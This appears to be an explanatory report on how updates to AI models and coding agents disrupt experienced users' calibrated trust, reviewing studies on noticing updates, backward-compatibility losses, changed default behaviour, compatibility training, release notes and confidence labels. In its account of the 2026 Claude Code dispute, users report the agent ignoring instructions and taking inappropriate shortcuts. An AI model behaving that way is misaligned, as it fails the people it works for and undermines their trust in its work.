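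In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) explains why relearning may be slow outside a game. Users often face what Hatherley calls *update opacity*, which means they can't tell why an updated system answers the same input differently. Suppose a diagnostic system suggests one disease for a patient before an update and another for an identical patient afterwards. If a colleague had changed their mind, the doctor could ask them why. The newer system's diagnosis isn't necessarily better, but she may assume it is, especially if she is tired.

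Such a change is even harder to recognize in a language model, because its answers to the same request vary even without an update, so one unexpected answer doesn't show that anything has changed.

### Do people notice an update?

Software can change without warning in high-stakes situations. In September 2023, after Tesla released a new test version of its driving software, one driver's car swerved towards the median of a highway at high speed. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) report in *What Lies Beneath?* that several other drivers had similar problems and that many people were confused about what had changed.

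Mohanty and colleagues studied a safer task, in which 252 people tried to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, and for each one the website randomly used one of two face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, to list possible matches. From the second search onwards, participants said whether they thought the model had changed since the previous search.

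Participants were right 49% of the time when judging whether the model had changed, roughly what they would have scored by guessing. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where the model had changed and 62% of those where it hadn't. The result is surprising because the old model listed 378 possible matches on average and the new one only 20, and participants could see the numbers for both searches when they answered.

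Participants rated the new model as more accurate (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100), and they benefited from it without knowing it was new. They found 63% of the correct matches on its lists, compared with 56% on the old model's. About 81% of the matches they reported were correct with either model. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement, but their comparison leaves out correct matches that the model didn't list. In a separate test, the new model listed 76% of all correct matches and the old one 54%. Multiplying the rates suggests that people found roughly 48% of all correct matches with the new model and 30% with the old one.

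This experiment shows how easily people can miss an update. It doesn't show how an update affects experienced users, because participants did only eight searches, with two models mixed at random, and had little chance to learn where either model failed.

Mohanty and colleagues also studied an announced update. They recruited ten active users of the photo identification website Civil War Photo Sleuth who already knew its old model. For two weeks, these users could switch between the old model and one labelled as new, and each kept a diary about ten photographs. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both together for 19.

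The users knew there was a new model but had to guess how it differed from the old one, and their guesses conflicted. One thought the new model focused on eyes and noses, another on facial hair, and a third on hairstyle. Someone else decided it could read words written on the photographs. Two thought the old model was slower, although both models took the same time. With ten photographs each, they had far too little evidence to test these theories. They could at least go back to the old model, which users of an AI assistant often can't do after an update.

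Telling users only that a model has changed may affect their trust without making it more accurate. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites a finding that just notifying people of an update can help repair trust after failures. If the update hasn't fixed those failures, the repaired trust will be too high.

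The evidence on language assistants is about how people word their requests. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed logs from a public chatbot site that offered GPT-3.5 and added GPT-4 in October 2023. Users generally settled into a few ways of phrasing requests within their first three to five sessions. By the time 246 of these users tried GPT-4, each was phrasing GPT-3.5 requests in much the same way every time. But their first requests to GPT-4 differed from their GPT-3.5 requests about as much as a new user's early requests differ from one another.

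Zhu and colleagues conclude that switching models made people explore again. But they compared the GPT-4 requests with the earlier GPT-3.5 requests, not with other GPT-4 requests, so a user who replaced one fixed phrasing with another would produce the same result. Some people may also have chosen GPT-4 for different kinds of task. Even if users did explore new ways of asking, they may not have checked the answers any more carefully.

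Zhu and colleagues also mention that after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, some users complained that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. Users are likely to notice that kind of change, but they can miss a wrong answer that looks right.

Nobody seems to have repeated Bansal and colleagues' experiment with a language assistant. Researchers would need to let people use one version long enough to learn its weaknesses, replace it with a version that has different weaknesses, and count the errors people then miss. They could tell half the participants about the update to find out whether a warning helps.

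### Distrusting what now works

Users can also fail to notice that an update has fixed something. In the 100-task example, the new version succeeds on 17 of the 20 tasks that the old one got wrong. These fixes don't lower the compatibility score, because they add no new errors, but the user gains little from them unless she changes her habits.

Outdated distrust wastes more time when the user avoids the assistant than when she keeps checking its work. If she keeps checking those 17 tasks, she wastes 34 minutes, but she can see that the assistant now gets them right and should soon check less. If she does them by hand instead, at 30 minutes each, she spends eight and a half hours on work the assistant could have done, and she doesn't see any results from it that could change her mind.

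Even people who see every result may not adjust their trust. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) showed 80 people 300 images each and asked whether each image contained more orange or more blue. An automated aid recommended an answer, and participants learned the correct one after each image. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in 10-point steps for one group and fell in the same steps for the other.

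Trust didn't change detectably in either group. People who had started with the perfect aid trusted their aid more throughout, apparently even at the end, when it was no better than a coin toss and the other group's was always right. However, participants rated only one statement, that they could trust the system, and such ratings can miss changes in behavior.

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) measured reliance directly in a similar experiment without feedback. Participants answered before they saw the aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Their stated trust again didn't follow the aid's reliability, but their reliance did change. When the aid disagreed with them, participants whose aid improved became more likely to switch to its answer, by an estimated 10 percentage points over the experiment,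 while those whose aid got worse became about 15 points less likely to switch. Neither trend was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was.

These people may have had tacit knowledge of the aid's reliability that didn't show up in their ratings. But they could also have switched more often without learning anything about the aid, because a better aid disagrees with people mainly when they are wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers to begin with.

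Trust can fall even while an aid improves. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes an experiment in which an aid went from 50% to 100% correct over 300 trials, but users' trust kept dropping. The users didn't find out which answers were correct, so they couldn't directly see the improvement.

When people do get feedback, they may relearn which answers to trust but remain too cautious overall. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on whether an AI's answers were right. After the AI gave a few confident but wrong answers, people became worse at telling which of its answers were right. They began to improve again about 25 examples later, but they still bet less than before, so they and the AI earned less together.

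After an incompatible update, a user who discovers a few of the 12 new errors might stop trusting the assistant with anything and check all 100 tasks, which takes 200 minutes. If she learned exactly where the new version fails, she would need to check only 15 tasks, which takes 30 minutes.

Seeing an improvement may restore trust better than hearing about it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research on robots in which apologies, explanations and promises didn't fully restore trust after repeated failures, but trust rose above its original level when people saw that the system had improved. This could help a user who still does by hand what her assistant can now do. But in the 100-task example, a company could demonstrate the new version on only the 17 tasks it has fixed. The results would be genuine, but they might make the user more confident about the 80 tasks she doesn't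 check, 12 of which the assistant now gets wrong.

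## How much of what users know carries over to a new model?

In the 100-task example, the updated version failed 15% of the tasks the old version got right. Researchers comparing real language models have measured losses from under 3% to over 50%, depending on the task, the versions and the wording of the request.

### How often do updates break what worked?

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five pairs of successive open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. These models are far smaller than those behind leading assistants. Both versions in each pair answered the same questions, and the researchers turned off the randomness that normally makes answers vary. The table gives the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version got wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility score.

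| Benchmark | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 2.6% | 23.6% |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 10.1% | 14.0% |
| Multiple choice, many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 24.7% | 29.3% |
| Multiple choice, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.4% | 47.2% |

The new version scored higher overall in 29 of the 30 comparisons. Gemma 2, for instance, beat Gemma 1.1 by 18 percentage points on HumanEval but failed 17 of the 67 problems that Gemma 1.1 solved.

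Some of the highest figures overstate what a user would lose. The old versions got only about 30% of the GPQA questions right, and guessing among four options would get 25%. If a model and its successor both guess, the successor will on average miss three-quarters of the questions the first model got right, even though neither knew the answers. Heavy users rely mostly on an assistant for things it usually gets right, and the losses on those tasks can be much smaller. Qwen2.5 solved about nine in ten of the school maths problems, and Qwen3 failed only 2.6% of the ones Qwen2.5 had solved.

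Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign for answers that an update breaks. They tested each version's confidence in its answer and several measures of how much the two versions disagreed. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions, and the disagreement measures helped more often on code and harder maths, but no measure worked best in every case.

The old version's confidence helped predict which answers would break on MMLU-Pro, where a broken answer had lower confidence than a surviving one 74% to 84% of the time. On HumanEval the range was 44% to 64%, where chance would give 50%, though each pair of models had at most 17 broken answers to compare. All these signals come from inside the models, so a user who sees only finished text has even less information for predicting which answers will break.

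For newer commercial models, the best evidence comes from a narrow task. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query, and counted a grade as right if it matched a human's. They used the same two prompts throughout and changed only the model. One prompt asks directly for a grade, and the other takes the model through a *rubric*, a list of questions that the passage might answer.

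| Update | Prompt | Grades right, old → new | Old version's correct grades lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | Direct | 58% → 37% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | Rubric | 45% → 48% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | Direct | 43% → 50% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | Rubric | 49% → 53% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | Direct | 48% → 49% | 5% |
| Llama 3 → Llama 3.1 | Direct | 23% → 38% | 29% |

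The percentages in the third column are averages over two sets of queries. The percentages in the last column are approximate and higher than the rates Yu and colleagues give. They describe the first update as losing 28% of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but the 28% makes sense as a share of all grades, which means that GPT-5 Mini lost nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had right. If GPT-5 Mini had kept 72% of those correct grades, it would have got at least 42% of all grades right, and it got only 37%.

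GPT-5 Mini may still understand the passages just as well. When Yu and colleagues examined why newer Gemini models got some grades wrong that older ones had gotten right, they often found that the newer model had applied the criteria more strictly or given one detail too much weight. A model that draws the line between a 1 and a 2 in a different place will disagree with the human graders more often, even if its understanding is no worse. That disrupts work that depends on the old line as much as a decline in understanding would.

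The smallest losses are uncertain too. When Yu and colleagues ran a model again, its overall score hardly changed, but individual grades can change while the total stays the same. So some of the 5% loss between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 may be noise.

### What users never had to ask for

After months with an assistant, people know what it will do without being asked. Suppose the developer's agent has always written a second script to undo each migration. She never asked for it and may never have thought about it, but she relies on it when something goes wrong. If a new model stops writing these scripts, it hasn't violated any of her instructions, so she can't find out what is missing by rereading them.

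Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well such unstated expectations carry over. They drew up 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of a job's 20 requirements and left out the rest. The researchers used simple programs and a language model to judge whether the outputs met each requirement. In a sample, the language model's judgements agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

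In 41.1% of cases, models met a requirement at least 98% of the time without being told to. To see how updates affected this, Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most results stayed the same or improved, but in 22.9% of cases the new version met the requirement less often than the old one. Drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements (5.9%) as for stated ones. After one update to GPT-4o, which kept the same name, the model was 48% less likely to write something a reader could skim.

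Yang and colleagues suggest that newer models follow instructions better, which makes stated requirements more likely to be met, but that unstated requirements depend on default behaviour, which can change with each version. Much of what heavy users know but can't put into words is probably about these defaults, so it may not carry over to a new model.

Even a small risk for each default adds up. If a user depends on 20 defaults, and each has an independent 5.9% chance of dropping sharply in an update, there is a 70% chance that at least one will. If each risk were half as large, the chance would be 45%. The true figures could be higher, because the 5.9% includes requirements that had little room to drop, since the old version seldom met them.

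She can't easily protect herself by writing down all her requirements, since she may not know what she depends on. Some requirements also apply only occasionally. A reminder about visas matters only for foreign trips, so she could read a dozen travel plans from a new model without discovering that it no longer gives one. Models may also follow a long list of instructions less reliably. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, the models' success at meeting the stated ones fell by as much as 19%, although current models probably do better.

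Yang and colleagues think this matters less to ordinary users than to companies that build products on a model, because an ordinary user can keep asking until an answer is good enough. But asking again helps only if the user notices that something is missing, and a heavy user who makes the same kind of request every week may have stopped checking the answers.

### Which knowledge should last?

These results suggest that a heavy user has three kinds of knowledge, which depend on the model to different degrees. Knowledge of her own work, and the habit of checking it, should last longest. Beliefs about which kinds of task the assistant does well should go out of date as models improve. Knowledge of a model's quirks, and of the wording that suits it, should carry over least. This is an inference, since none of the studies above followed users through an update to see what knowledge they could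 still use.

The developer's knowledge that a bad migration could waste 200 minutes of her team's time doesn't depend on which model wrote the migration. The survey by Ververs and colleagues gives some support for the idea that this kind of knowledge lasts. They used early adopters' blogs from 2025 to predict who would do 15 of the activities in the 2026 survey. Agent users' answers matched 11 of the predictions, contradicted two and were unclear on the other two. People still decided what a task had to achieve and when to clean up code. The two contradicted predictions were about choosing information and splitting up work, which people now shared with agents. Ververs and colleagues attribute this change to better agents.

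We would expect that pattern if developers' knowledge of their own work outlasts their beliefs about agents, but the evidence is thin, since it comes from comparing four prominent engineers with 171 other people. Developers may also keep certain decisions for themselves because they feel responsible for them, whatever they know about the agent.

Checking habits can also go out of date. If reading a migration takes 2 minutes and a missed error wastes 200, reading stops being worthwhile once the agent gets more than 99% of migrations right. A particular way of checking can stop working with a new model. Newer Gemini models lost some correct grades when using the rubric, and in 18% of those cases the model's written reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted it. Someone who had learned to check the old version by skimming its reasoning would have missed all of these errors. It therefore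 makes sense to keep checking high-stakes work, even when the method of checking has to change.

In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, says her team leaves style and much of the bug-catching to Claude and has people review legal risks and security-sensitive code. She expects the balance between trusting and verifying to keep changing as models improve. This is a company's opinion about its own product, given without supporting data.

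After an update, users' beliefs about what a model does well seem more likely to stay true than their beliefs about what it does badly. In Sheng and Lu's comparisons, scores almost always rose, so "it's good at school maths" almost always remained true, while "it's bad at hard maths" was less reliable. Some scores also rose much more than others. Between Gemma 1.1 and Gemma 2, the score on MATH rose by 32 points but the score on GPQA by fewer than 8, so a user who had ranked tasks by how well the old version did them might need a new ranking. Even when a model improves at a kind of task overall, an update can make it fail on particular questions it used to answer correctly.

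The relevance grades show that what a user knows about wording can become wrong within one version. With GPT-4o Mini, a user who compared the two prompts would have chosen the direct one, which got 58% of grades right against 45% for the rubric. The same comparison with GPT-5 Mini would have favoured the rubric, which got 48% right against 37% for the direct prompt. The step from Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 suggests that smaller updates do less harm, so a user's favourite wording might keep working through several minor releases and then fail with the next generation.

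### The jump in late 2025

Coding agents became much more reliable in late 2025, which made many experienced users' caution outdated. Ververs and colleagues point to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November, after which mainstream developers adopted agents faster. Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December.

The four early adopters had formed their rules before November, including splitting up work themselves. By the summer of 2026, 43% of surveyed agent users thought the agent should do most or all of the splitting, and only 27% thought people should.

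An old rule may well have been right when the user adopted it. Suppose a developer can describe a large job to an agent in 10 minutes, or split it into five pieces and spend 10 minutes describing each. The pieces always work, but the large job fails half the time, and each failure wastes two hours. Splitting takes 50 minutes, while handing over the whole job takes 10 + 0.5 × 120 = 70 minutes on average. If a new model reduces the failure rate to 10%, handing over the whole job takes 22 minutes on average. Splitting now wastes an average of 28 minutes per job, but the developer has no reason to question the habit, because the pieces still work.

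People who rarely use agents may have even more outdated ideas of what agents can do. In the same survey, 66% of agent users would let the agent do most or all of the work of implementing and testing a change, compared with 21% of non-users. Non-users were also less than half as likely to leave throwaway prototypes to an agent (38%). Twenty-seven respondents had tried a coding agent only once or twice, and some of them may have been remembering a much weaker one. But the gap could also exist because people who don't want to delegate have less reason to start using agents.

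Ververs and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone was too cautious, or for how long. Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly that winter, which would fit users gradually catching up, though there are other possible explanations.

### Can users tell that a model has changed?

Users have often complained that a model has got worse, and companies have often denied it. The Decoder traces the pattern to ChatGPT in late 2023. Complaints continued through later versions of GPT-4, and users made similar ones about Claude in 2024. One explanation is that people get used to what a model can do and start to expect too much.

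The 2023 dispute was hard to settle partly because a model can change without getting worse overall. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou as early evidence that successive versions of the same service can behave differently on tasks such as coding and reasoning, though such studies covered few models.

In 2025, some users' complaints that Claude had got worse turned out to be right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. One, from August 5, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. After a routine change on August 29, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback,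 and its own evaluations didn't detect the decline. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found part of the episode notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

The early complainers may still have been mostly wrong about their own cases. Suppose that half of the users affected by a fault complain, and that 1% of all other users complain anyway. The fault would then account for only 29% of complaints if it affected 0.8% of users, but 90% if it affected 16%. How strongly a complaint points to the fault can therefore change from one month to the next, and the person complaining can't tell that it has changed.

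Users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had complained about it since the launch of a new model in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team investigated and found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made answers switch language affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions were also running so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, which made it less accurate, and users were connecting more outside tools. Some users may therefore have been right that Codex was doing worse for them, but wrong to blame the model, because they were using it differently.

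The best-documented dispute of 2026 was over Claude Code. By April, some of Anthropic's most prolific users were complaining that Claude ignored instructions and took inappropriate shortcuts (Fortune, 2026). VentureBeat describes a widely shared claim that Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% on a benchmark, but the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks in both, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, argued more carefully, using 6,852 session files, that Claude had reasoned less since February. Anthropic disputed her main conclusion and said that one of the changes she cited only hid the reasoning from view.

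Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that three changes had made the product worse.

| What changed | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | March 4 to April 7 | Users found it less intelligent |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
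| A new instruction limited the length of its text | April 16 to 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Users were right that quality had fallen, and they noticed before the company could reproduce the problem. They were less reliable about the cause. Some had accused Anthropic of secretly weakening the model to save computing power, but the faults were in the software around the model. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models on purpose, but outsiders can't check this. The three changes don't explain why the decline Laurenzo reported began in February, although that month Anthropic had changed how Opus 4.6 decides how much to reason.

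For a user deciding when to trust an assistant, it hardly matters whether a change is in the model or in the software around it. Claude Code's weaknesses changed while the model name on the screen stayed the same. The first change lowered a default setting. Anthropic announced it in a message inside the product and later made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the lower default.

Similar complaints continued after April. According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, the head of Codex said in May that the team had fixed two issues that could explain reports of worse performance from GPT-5.5. In July, Grush wrote in *I used to love Claude* (2026) that Claude had begun to misread his intentions more often. The cause could be a real change in newer models, bad luck or a change in what he was asking for, and a few weeks of one person's chats aren't enough to tell which.

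These cases don't necessarily contradict the photograph experiment, in which people did no better than guessing at whether a model had changed. That experiment tested individuals after a handful of searches, while the complaints about Claude Code came from many people with long experience of it. Companies also look into the complaints that grow loud, and nobody hears about changes that users missed, so the confirmed cases can't show how often users notice.

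An individual user has almost no chance of noticing a small change in the error rate. Suppose the 3% drop meant that Claude Code succeeded on 87% of a user's tasks instead of 90%. By the rule of thumb used earlier, she would need the results of nearly 1,800 tasks before the change and as many after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 20 tasks a day, that would take about 90 working days on each side of the change, but the instruction was in force for only four days.

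Users mostly reported behaviour they could see, such as Claude forgetting things, repeating itself or switching to Thai. Knowledge of a model's quirks may be the first to go out of date, but users can see when it does. If the April bug had made Claude Code write slightly worse tests without making it seem forgetful, far fewer people would have complained, and Anthropic might not have looked for it.

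## What can developers do to keep users' trust accurate?

Before a company updates its assistant, it can run the old and new versions on the same thousands of tasks and find errors that an individual user would almost certainly miss. It can then try to train those errors away, or at least tell users about them. It can also design the assistant so that misplaced trust does less damage.

### Training the new version to keep what worked

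Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that rises as the model's answers get worse. The usual loss ignores the previous version, so a new error counts no more than an old one. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which makes the loss

*L* + *λD*.

*L* is the usual loss. *D*, called *dissonance*, equals the new model's loss on examples the old model got right, and zero on all other examples. The weight *λ* sets how much *D* counts. At *λ* = 1, an error on an example the old model got right counts twice as much as any other error, and at *λ* = 4 it counts five times as much.

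Raising *λ* makes an update more compatible but eventually less accurate. When Bansal and colleagues tried this on their data about reoffending, loans and hospital deaths, the first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, and later gains reduced it more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions, which worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its confidence scores were less reliable.

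A small loss of accuracy can be worthwhile for experienced users. In the 100-task example, the update got 85 tasks right and made 12 new errors. Suppose the company could instead release a more compatible version that gets 83 right but makes only 3 new errors. As before, a check takes 2 minutes and a missed error loses 20 minutes.

| What the user checks | 85 right, 12 new errors | 83 right, 3 new errors |
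|---|---|---|
| Only the 20 tasks the old version got wrong | 280 min | 100 min |
| Everything | 200 min | 200 min |
| Nothing | 300 min | 340 min |

The compatible version is much better for users who knew the old version well, and slightly worse for users who never check the assistant's answers. A company that looks only at average accuracy will choose the other version.

Nobody seems to have tested how people do with a model trained this way. Bansal and colleagues chose Marvin's errors themselves in the assembly-line game, so the game shows that players benefit from a compatible update, but it doesn't show that the new loss would produce one.

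Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models in *MUSCLE*. They took a new model already trained for one task and trained it further on the same examples. Whenever it predicted the next piece of text correctly, they trained it to match the predictions it had made before this further training more closely, and whenever it was wrong, to match the old model's.

In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this approach reduced new errors, meaning questions that the old model answered correctly and the new one got wrong, from 10.3% to 6.1% of a multiple-choice test of language understanding. It also raised accuracy from 73% to 80%, so the model made about a quarter fewer errors overall. That improvement alone would probably reduce new errors by about a quarter, which is more than half of the 41% reduction.

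The method did little when the new model was much better than the old one. On the same test, an update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 broke slightly more answers with the method than without it. On school maths, where Phi 1 solved only 3% of the problems, learning from Phi 1 lowered its successor's score from 30% to 27%. However, experienced users probably need compatibility most when two versions are about equally accurate, because the update then brings new errors with little gain in accuracy.

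Echterhoff and colleagues warn that the new model could also pick up the old one's biases. They see some value in keeping old mistakes, because users may have learned to cope with them. This benefit is doubtful for new users, who have to learn about the mistakes from scratch.

Compatibility can also make it harder for a model to learn new things. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method for classifiers that protects the *margin*, or how far the right answer scores above the alternatives, in categories the old version had been trained to recognize. When the margin is small, an update can easily turn a right answer into a wrong one. But protecting the old categories can leave the model worse at recognizing new ones.

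These methods also need examples with known answers. A company could collect them for the most common tasks, but could hardly cover everything people ask a general assistant to do.

A developer could instead keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new version seems most likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests. In the best of the three cases they discuss, this method repaired 29% of the broken answers on a programming test and raised the overall score by 1.8 percentage points, or about 3 problems out of 164. There was no clear net gain in the other two cases, because the old version also failed at some things the new one could do.

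### Fixed versions, notice and release notes

Companies can also let customers decide when to switch to a new version. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises people who build software on language models to use a fixed version where one is available. It also recommends rerunning tests after every update, even a minor one, and keeping a few "canary" cases that reveal when a model's typical behaviour has changed.

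Developers eventually retire fixed versions of their models. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialized variants, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. It lists each model's shutdown date and a recommended replacement. For example, it announced on June 2, 2026 that one of its image models would shut down on December 1.

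These promises cover OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. People who use ChatGPT directly may have less control. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT 4o model* describes users' passionate campaign to keep GPT-4o, and says the end of API access raised questions about how long the model would stay in consumer products.

Waiting can make an update less disruptive. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested three successive OpenAI models on 900 benchmark questions, asking each model each question 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was too large to be chance.

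| Questions that got reliably worse | GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Olympiad maths | 6.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Following exact instructions | 8.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Someone who took both updates would have seen answers get worse on 6% of the maths questions after the first and 15% after the second. Going straight from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have seen answers get worse on only 5%, because some of the changes cancelled out. But they would have missed GPT-5.5, the best of the three at those questions.

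The figures probably overstate what happens to tasks that users trust the assistant with. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks with many questions that the models got right only some of the time, and left out several well-known ones with more stable results.

Going back to an old version is disruptive too. Yu and colleagues report a regression rate for their models that grade search results, which measures how many correct grades are lost in a switch. With the direct prompt, the rate was 6.7% for moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 but 21.8% for moving back, because moving back would undo most of the update's improvements.

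Besides advance notice of a model change, customers need to know what will get worse. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers publish release notes but rarely disclose regressions. OpenAI's *Changelog* for early November 2026, for example, announces a cybersecurity model, two image models and outgoing phone calls. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts of faults in their coding agents, but only after users complained.

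In Xu and Wu's results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the test of following exact instructions under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking overlooked small differences in format. A company could have used these results to write a more useful note, telling users that the new model follows instructions about as well as before but is more likely to get the exact format wrong. Someone whose software reads the model's output would then know to check the format, and most other users could ignore the warning.

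Many regressions can't be described in a sentence like that. Bansal and colleagues point out that an update can change a model's errors in arbitrary ways, and that it is often impossible to summarize the changes in terms people understand. Frequent updates would also force users to keep relearning when to trust the model. A company that publishes its regressions may look worse than a competitor that doesn't.

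No published user study appears to test whether notices about updates make users' trust more accurate. A good study would give experienced users an updated assistant with no notice, a notice that something had changed, or a notice of what got worse, and count the errors each group missed. The users of the photo identification website, who knew only that there was a new model, formed conflicting theories about it. A specific notice might have prevented that, or they might have read too much into it.

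### Replaying a user's past tasks

Release notes cover changes for all users, but each user mostly needs to know how an update affects her own tasks. With her permission, a company could save some of her past tasks and run the new version on them after an update. It should choose the kinds of tasks she no longer checks, since she will catch new errors in the others anyway.

If a share *r* of those tasks now fails, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* replayed tasks is

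1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Tasks replayed | 12% now fail | 5% now fail | 2% now fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 40% | 18% |
| 25 | 96% | 72% | 40% |
| 50 | 99.8% | 92% | 64% |

So 25 tasks will nearly always expose an update that breaks 12% of the tasks she trusts the assistant with, but will usually miss one that breaks 2%. Missing the second update may not matter much. If an error loses her 20 minutes, checking is worthwhile only when more than 10% of tasks fail, so she should respond to the first update but not to the second. If an error loses her 200 minutes, however, even a 2% failure rate justifies checking, and 25 tasks are too few to detect it reliably.

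A single failure is weak evidence that an update has broken something. Because a language model's answers vary, a task that succeeds 98% of the time will sometimes fail without any update. In a test of 25 such tasks, there is a 40% chance of at least one failure even when nothing has changed. Waiting for two failures lowers the chance of a false alarm to 9%, and still gives an 82% chance of catching an update that breaks 12% of tasks.

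Running each failed task several more times on both versions would be better. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller models in which asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions. Rerunning a task on the old version is possible only while that version is available, which is another reason to give notice before retiring it.

Checking 25 results by hand would take 50 minutes. In the 100-task example, a user who learned that the update had made her old habits unsafe could save 80 minutes per 100 tasks by checking everything. At 20 tasks a day, the time saved would exceed the time spent on the replay after a little over three days, or sooner if the tasks come with automatic tests.

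Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a question, because the company has to restore the project to its state at the time. It also has to store private code. A message saying that all 25 tasks passed could also make a user too confident about new kinds of work that the replay didn't cover.

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes something similar for companies that build on language models. They would keep test cases for each kind of risk, and if a new model failed too many, they would review it before putting it into use. Nobody seems to have tested whether replays would help individual users keep their trust accurate.

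### Confidence scores and questions

If an assistant reliably signalled when it might be wrong, users wouldn't have to relearn its weaknesses after each update. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how people respond to such signals. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose an answer, saw an AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own.

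The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the twenty puzzles. Its confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and showed medium confidence on the other five.

Seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence label was helpful but by only 2 when it was misleading. Participants were more likely to abandon a right answer when the AI was wrong with high confidence than when it was wrong with low confidence. When the AI was right with low confidence, participants who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it.

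This shows that people take confidence labels seriously, which makes misleading labels dangerous. It doesn't show how much helpful labels would improve matters, because every participant saw a mix of helpful and misleading labels, with no unlabeled answers for comparison. The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, always in the same order, so some of the gap could come from the puzzles.

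Fregosi and colleagues also use "calibrated" unusually, applying it to single answers, so that any confident wrong answer counts as miscalibrated. But a well-calibrated assistant will be wrong one time in ten when it says it is 90% sure. Their experiment compares labels that turned out to be helpful with ones that turned out to be misleading, and even a perfectly calibrated assistant would produce some of both.

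They chose words over percentages because people interpret percentages differently. For example, 75% counted as high confidence in one earlier study and medium in another. But a user deciding whether to check an answer needs something close to a number. With the same costs as before, she should check an answer with a 75% chance of being right, whether it is labeled "high" or "medium".

Companies would have to keep confidence scores accurate after every update. Bansal and colleagues note that classifiers' scores are often badly calibrated, and that sometimes there is no meaningful way to define confidence. For an agent that edits 30 files, a single score could refer to the plan, the code or the chance that nothing breaks.

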